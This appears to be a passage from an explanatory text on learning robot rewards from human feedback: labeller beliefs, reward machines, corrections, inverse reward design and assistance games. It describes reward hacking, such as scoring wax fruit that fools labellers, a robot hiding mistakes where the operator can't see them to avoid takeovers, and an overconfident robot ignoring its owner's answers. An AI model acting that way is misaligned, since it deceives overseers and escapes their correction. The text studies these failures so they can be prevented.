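An ordinary reward model that could tell the two fruits apart would learn from the second clip that wax is worth 1. A program that models the labeller's belief learns from that clip only that real apricots are worth 1, which it had already learned. It leaves the value of wax open until the third clip determines it. The program can then score the second clip 0, although the labeller gave it 1.

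In the general version, each attempt has a list of features, each present in some amount. The attempt's value is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by the feature's worth. The labeller's score is the same sum, but with the amounts the labeller believes are present. Some ambiguity remains if changing the worths can alter the value of some possible attempt without altering any of the scores.

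The ambiguity disappears if the true feature list of every possible attempt is a weighted sum of the lists the labeller believed when scoring the clips. For the apricots, those lists are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and any list is a weighted sum of these two. Lang and Forré give a similar example in which an evaluator misses a security flaw in a program. A function that rewards security flaws then fits all the feedback until the evaluator scores a program with a flaw they recognise.

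Prior knowledge can replace some of the feedback. In another example, a child scores stories that differ in four features, including scariness and moral lessons. Four suitable stories are enough to work out how much the child values each feature, or three if we already know that the value of scariness is exactly the negative of the value of moral lessons.

The labeller doesn't even have to be sure. Suppose someone thinks that a fruit is real with 70% probability and gives the clip 0.7. Then

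0.7r + 0.3f = 0.7

and since r is 1, f must be 0. But the program has to know that the probability was 70%. If it assumes 80%, it will conclude that f is −0.5, and if it assumes 60%, that f is 0.25. A modest error about the labeller's belief therefore becomes a larger error about what the labeller wants.

The program must also know what happened. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a learner whose beliefs about hidden states are inaccurate. These inaccuracies add an error to the learned reward, separate from the error caused by having a limited number of comparisons. More comparisons would reduce the error from limited comparisons but would not correct the learner's beliefs.

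A labeller can also be wrong about the robot's skill, as *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) explains. Suppose one clip ends as the robot tosses an apricot towards the plate, and another ends as it carries one there. The robot succeeds with 40% of its tosses and 80% of its carries. A labeller who thinks 95% of tosses succeed will prefer the first clip, even after seeing everything in both clips correctly. The program needs information about how skilful the labeller thinks the robot is to interpret this choice.

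### Using a larger model of the labeller

Nobody can list all the features in a person's head, so Lang and Forré let the program use a larger model that covers the person's own, meaning that it can represent every combination of true values and human scores that the person's model can. A larger model covers the person's if, for example, one fixed linear translation turns its features into the person's features, both for what happened and for what the person believes happened. If the clips also remove all the ambiguity in the larger model, the program will infer the right values.

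A larger model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so it may need more varied clips or more assumptions. In one example, a hand has to press a button on a grid of four squares, and the labeller can't see how far up the grid the hand or the button is. The feedback is enough to identify the goal if turning or mirroring the scene is assumed not to change its value. Without this assumption, the program could give different rewards to two mirror-image scenes that look the same to the labeller, and no feedback would correct it.

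Lang and Forré suggest building the larger model from foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data. These would supply one set of features for what happened and another for what the labeller believes. The program would use the second set to find the worths that best explain people's scores, then apply those worths to the first set. Sparse autoencoders partly motivate the suggestion, because they translate a language model's internal activations into features people can interpret, using a linear map of the kind the theory requires.

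The work is theoretical, and the proposal for foundation models is preliminary. It also depends on solving a problem from earlier sections, because the first set of features has to describe the kitchen accurately in cases that fool the labeller.

### Labelling facts and writing the rule

People can also label facts and leave the scoring to a rule. For each frame, a labeller might answer three questions: is the gripper holding an apricot, is there an apricot on the plate, and is there one on the floor? Networks learn to answer these questions for new frames. The designer then writes a reward machine, the small memory that earlier helped the robot return apricots to the right bowl, to combine the answers:

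1. The machine starts in a waiting state and moves to a holding state when the gripper holds an apricot.
2. From the holding state, it moves to a finished state when there is an apricot on the plate and the gripper has let go. This step earns a reward of 1.
3. If there is an apricot on the floor before then, it moves to a failed state, which it can't leave.

Asking people factual questions, and using a rule to compute reward from their answers, avoids the confusion between reward and value that can teach a robot to hold an apricot over the plate forever. A person who answers "yes, it is holding an apricot" has stated a fact, and the rule gives no reward for holding it. The designer can also change the goal without collecting new labels, for example by requiring two apricots.

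However, the designer has to think of every fact that matters in advance. The machine above gives the full reward to a robot that breaks a glass on the way to the plate. Factual labels can also be wrong for the same reasons as success labels. Someone who can't tell wax fruit from real fruit will answer "yes" to the question about the plate even when the fruit on it is wax.

### Unreliable detectors

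Even occasional detection errors can leave a reward machine in the wrong state, because its state carries over from one frame to the next. Suppose the detector for a held apricot gives a false alarm in 1% of frames, independently of the other frames. An attempt with 100 frames then has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, and one is enough to put the machine in the holding state when the gripper is empty.

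Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, address this by having the agent keep a probability for each state of the machine. Suppose the gripper closes on an apricot in one frame out of 100, and the detector reports 90% of these events as well as giving the 1% of false alarms. The probability that a report is correct is then

0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099) = 0.48

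so after a single report the agent should consider both states about equally likely.

Their system also learns the machine itself from the agent's attempts. It looks for the machine with the lowest sum of the length of its rules and the penalties for attempts that don't fit them. Rules that are three units longer are worth choosing only if they avoid more than three points of penalties. An isolated false alarm will therefore rarely change the machine. This doesn't protect against a detector that mistakes wax for fruit every time, because a machine built on its reports will fit them perfectly.

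In tests at various noise levels, agents that learned their machines this way did about as well as agents with hand-written ones, and better than a neural network that had to track the history itself. But the noise came from simulated sensors, and people's mistakes may be less random.

### Inferring the rule from behaviour

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) point out in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* that writing a reward machine by hand is laborious and error-prone. They infer both the machine and the events that drive it from behaviour, without any labels.

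The method looks for cases where the agent acts differently in the same situation. In the task with two bowls, a person holds an apricot up to the camera, then puts it back on the side it came from. The situation during the inspection is the same whether the apricot came from the left or the right, so the machine must be in different states after the two histories. A program collects many such pairs of histories and searches for a machine that separates every pair.

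Shehab and colleagues prove that the program needs to consider only histories no longer than the number of situations multiplied by the square of the largest number of states the machine might have. For 16 situations and at most three states, the limit is 144 steps. A more efficient version requests longer examples only where they would be informative.

Several machines can explain the same behaviour in a given environment, and the method finds one of them. In a kitchen whose only fruit is apricots, a machine that responds to apricots and one that responds to any fruit explain the behaviour equally well. The inferred events also have no names, so somebody would still have to find out that "event 3" means an apricot has left the left bowl. The proof assumes that the program knows how the world works and exactly how the agent behaves in it. The demonstrations use grid worlds, and a kitchen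 filmed by a camera has far more than 16 situations.

### Taking over the controls

A person with a joystick can produce an attempt's 700 motor numbers without thinking about them, even though nobody can judge the attempt by reading those numbers. In a demonstration, the person performs the whole task and the robot learns to produce similar commands in similar scenes. In a correction, the robot acts alone until the person sees it going wrong and takes over. The robot then learns from the commands the person used to recover.

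Corrections are useful because good demonstrators rarely make mistakes, so their demonstrations rarely show how to recover from one. Suppose an attempt consists of 20 movements, and the robot has a 5% chance of making a mistake in each. If the robot hasn't learned to recover, every mistake ruins the attempt, and it succeeds 36% of the time. If corrections teach it to recover from four mistakes out of five, each movement has only a 1% chance of ruining the attempt, and the robot succeeds 82% of the time.

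Copying commands also avoids optimising a flawed score, because the robot has no score to maximise. But a robot trained only on demonstrations can be far from reliable, as the initial policy in the drawer experiments was. Some systems, such as HIL-SERL and π*0.6, therefore combine commands with a learned reward or value function.

Learning from an operator's commands requires the robot's cameras to show whatever the operator is reacting to. Suppose the operator steers around a glass that the cameras don't show, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. A robot that learns the average command will go straight into the glass.

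It is also unclear how the program should interpret the absence of a takeover, since the operator may have approved or may have been looking away. If the program counts it as approval, it will record the wax apricot as approved whenever the operator fails to notice it. If the program also trains the robot to avoid takeovers, the robot again has a score to maximise, and it can raise that score by making mistakes where the operator can't see them.

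### Keeping every function that fits

The designer can also keep several functions that fit the labels, such as one that scores the apricot and one that scores the open gripper. The program can then search its unlabelled recordings for a recording on which they disagree, and ask a person about it.

In 2022, Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn proposed a way to find such functions, called diversify and disambiguate. It trains a network with several outputs so that every output matches the labels, but the outputs differ as much as possible on unlabelled data. A few extra labels then determine which output to keep. Training the outputs to differ matters because networks trained in the usual way on the same labels may all make the same mistake. That may be one reason why, in the backflip study, choosing clips by the disagreement among three reward models sometimes did worse than choosing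 them at random.

If each answer eliminates half of the remaining functions, ten answers are enough to pick one out of 1,000. But the unlabelled recordings must include scenes that divide the functions this well, or someone has to stage them. The person must also know the answer. "There is an apricot on the plate" and "it looks as if there is an apricot on the plate" disagree only in clips that mislead the person watching. If the program shows the person one of those clips, their answer will eliminate the right function unless somebody goes into the kitchen to check.

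Until it has an answer, the robot can act cautiously by judging each plan by its lowest score under any remaining function. Knocking down the wax apricot is worth 0.90 if looks are enough and 0 if the apricot has to be real, while placing a real one is worth 0.59 either way. A robot that averaged the two functions would choose the wax apricot if it put the probability that looks are enough above 66%, while a robot that goes by the lowest score always chooses the real one. This caution can also stop a robot from acting, because if it keeps enough functions, almost every plan will score low under at least one of them.

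### Treating the stated goal as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies similar caution to handwritten rewards. The robot assumes that the designer chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind. It then considers every true goal that would have made that reward a sensible choice.

The apricot robot's designer wrote the rule about 250 orange points while thinking of a kitchen without orange napkins. The rule would have worked equally well in that kitchen whatever napkins are worth, so the robot learns nothing from it about their value. A cautious robot therefore leaves the napkin alone and looks for an apricot. The original experiments used small grid worlds where the new element was lava, and cautious agents learned to go around it.

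This works only if the robot can identify which situations the designer had in mind and detect when it has left them. If its representation doesn't distinguish napkins from apricots, the robot won't detect anything new.

In an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had introduced a year earlier, a person and a robot pursue the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. The robot treats everything the person does, including labelling, correcting the robot and trying to switch it off, as evidence about the goal. It also has a reason to ask before acting.

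Suppose the robot estimates that moving a napkin to reach the plate has a 70% chance of being worth 1 to the owner and a 30% chance of being worth −2. Going ahead is worth 0.7 − 0.6, or 0.1, on average. If the robot asks first and the owner always answers correctly, the average is 0.7, because the owner stops it in the bad cases. If the owner answers wrongly 20% of the time, the average is 0.44. Asking is worse than going ahead only if the owner is wrong more than about 46% of the time.

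The benefit of asking depends on the robot being uncertain. If it is 99% sure that the owner wants the napkin moved, going ahead is worth 0.97, while asking an owner who is wrong 5% of the time is worth 0.94. The robot will therefore go ahead, even if its confidence comes from a mistaken idea of how the owner's behaviour relates to what the owner wants. If the robot has already ruled out the right goal, the owner's later answers can't make it reconsider that goal.

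### What each method needs

| Method | What people supply | Difficulty that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of single actions | A rating for each action before they see its result | One-step tricks, and good actions whose purpose people can't see |
| Correcting for the labeller's beliefs | Ordinary scores for clips that include recognisable fakes | Finding out what really happened and what the labeller believed |
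| Facts and a reward machine | Answers to simple questions, and usually the rule that combines them | Facts that the recording hides or that nobody thought to include |
| Demonstrations and corrections | Motor commands | Reacting to things the robot can't observe, and interpreting the absence of a correction |
| Several functions that fit the labels | Extra labels where the functions disagree | Questions people can't answer correctly from the recording |
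| Inverse reward design | A written reward and the situations it was meant for | Noticing that a situation is new |
| Assistance games | Any behaviour that gives evidence of the goal | An accurate model of how people's behaviour relates to what they want |
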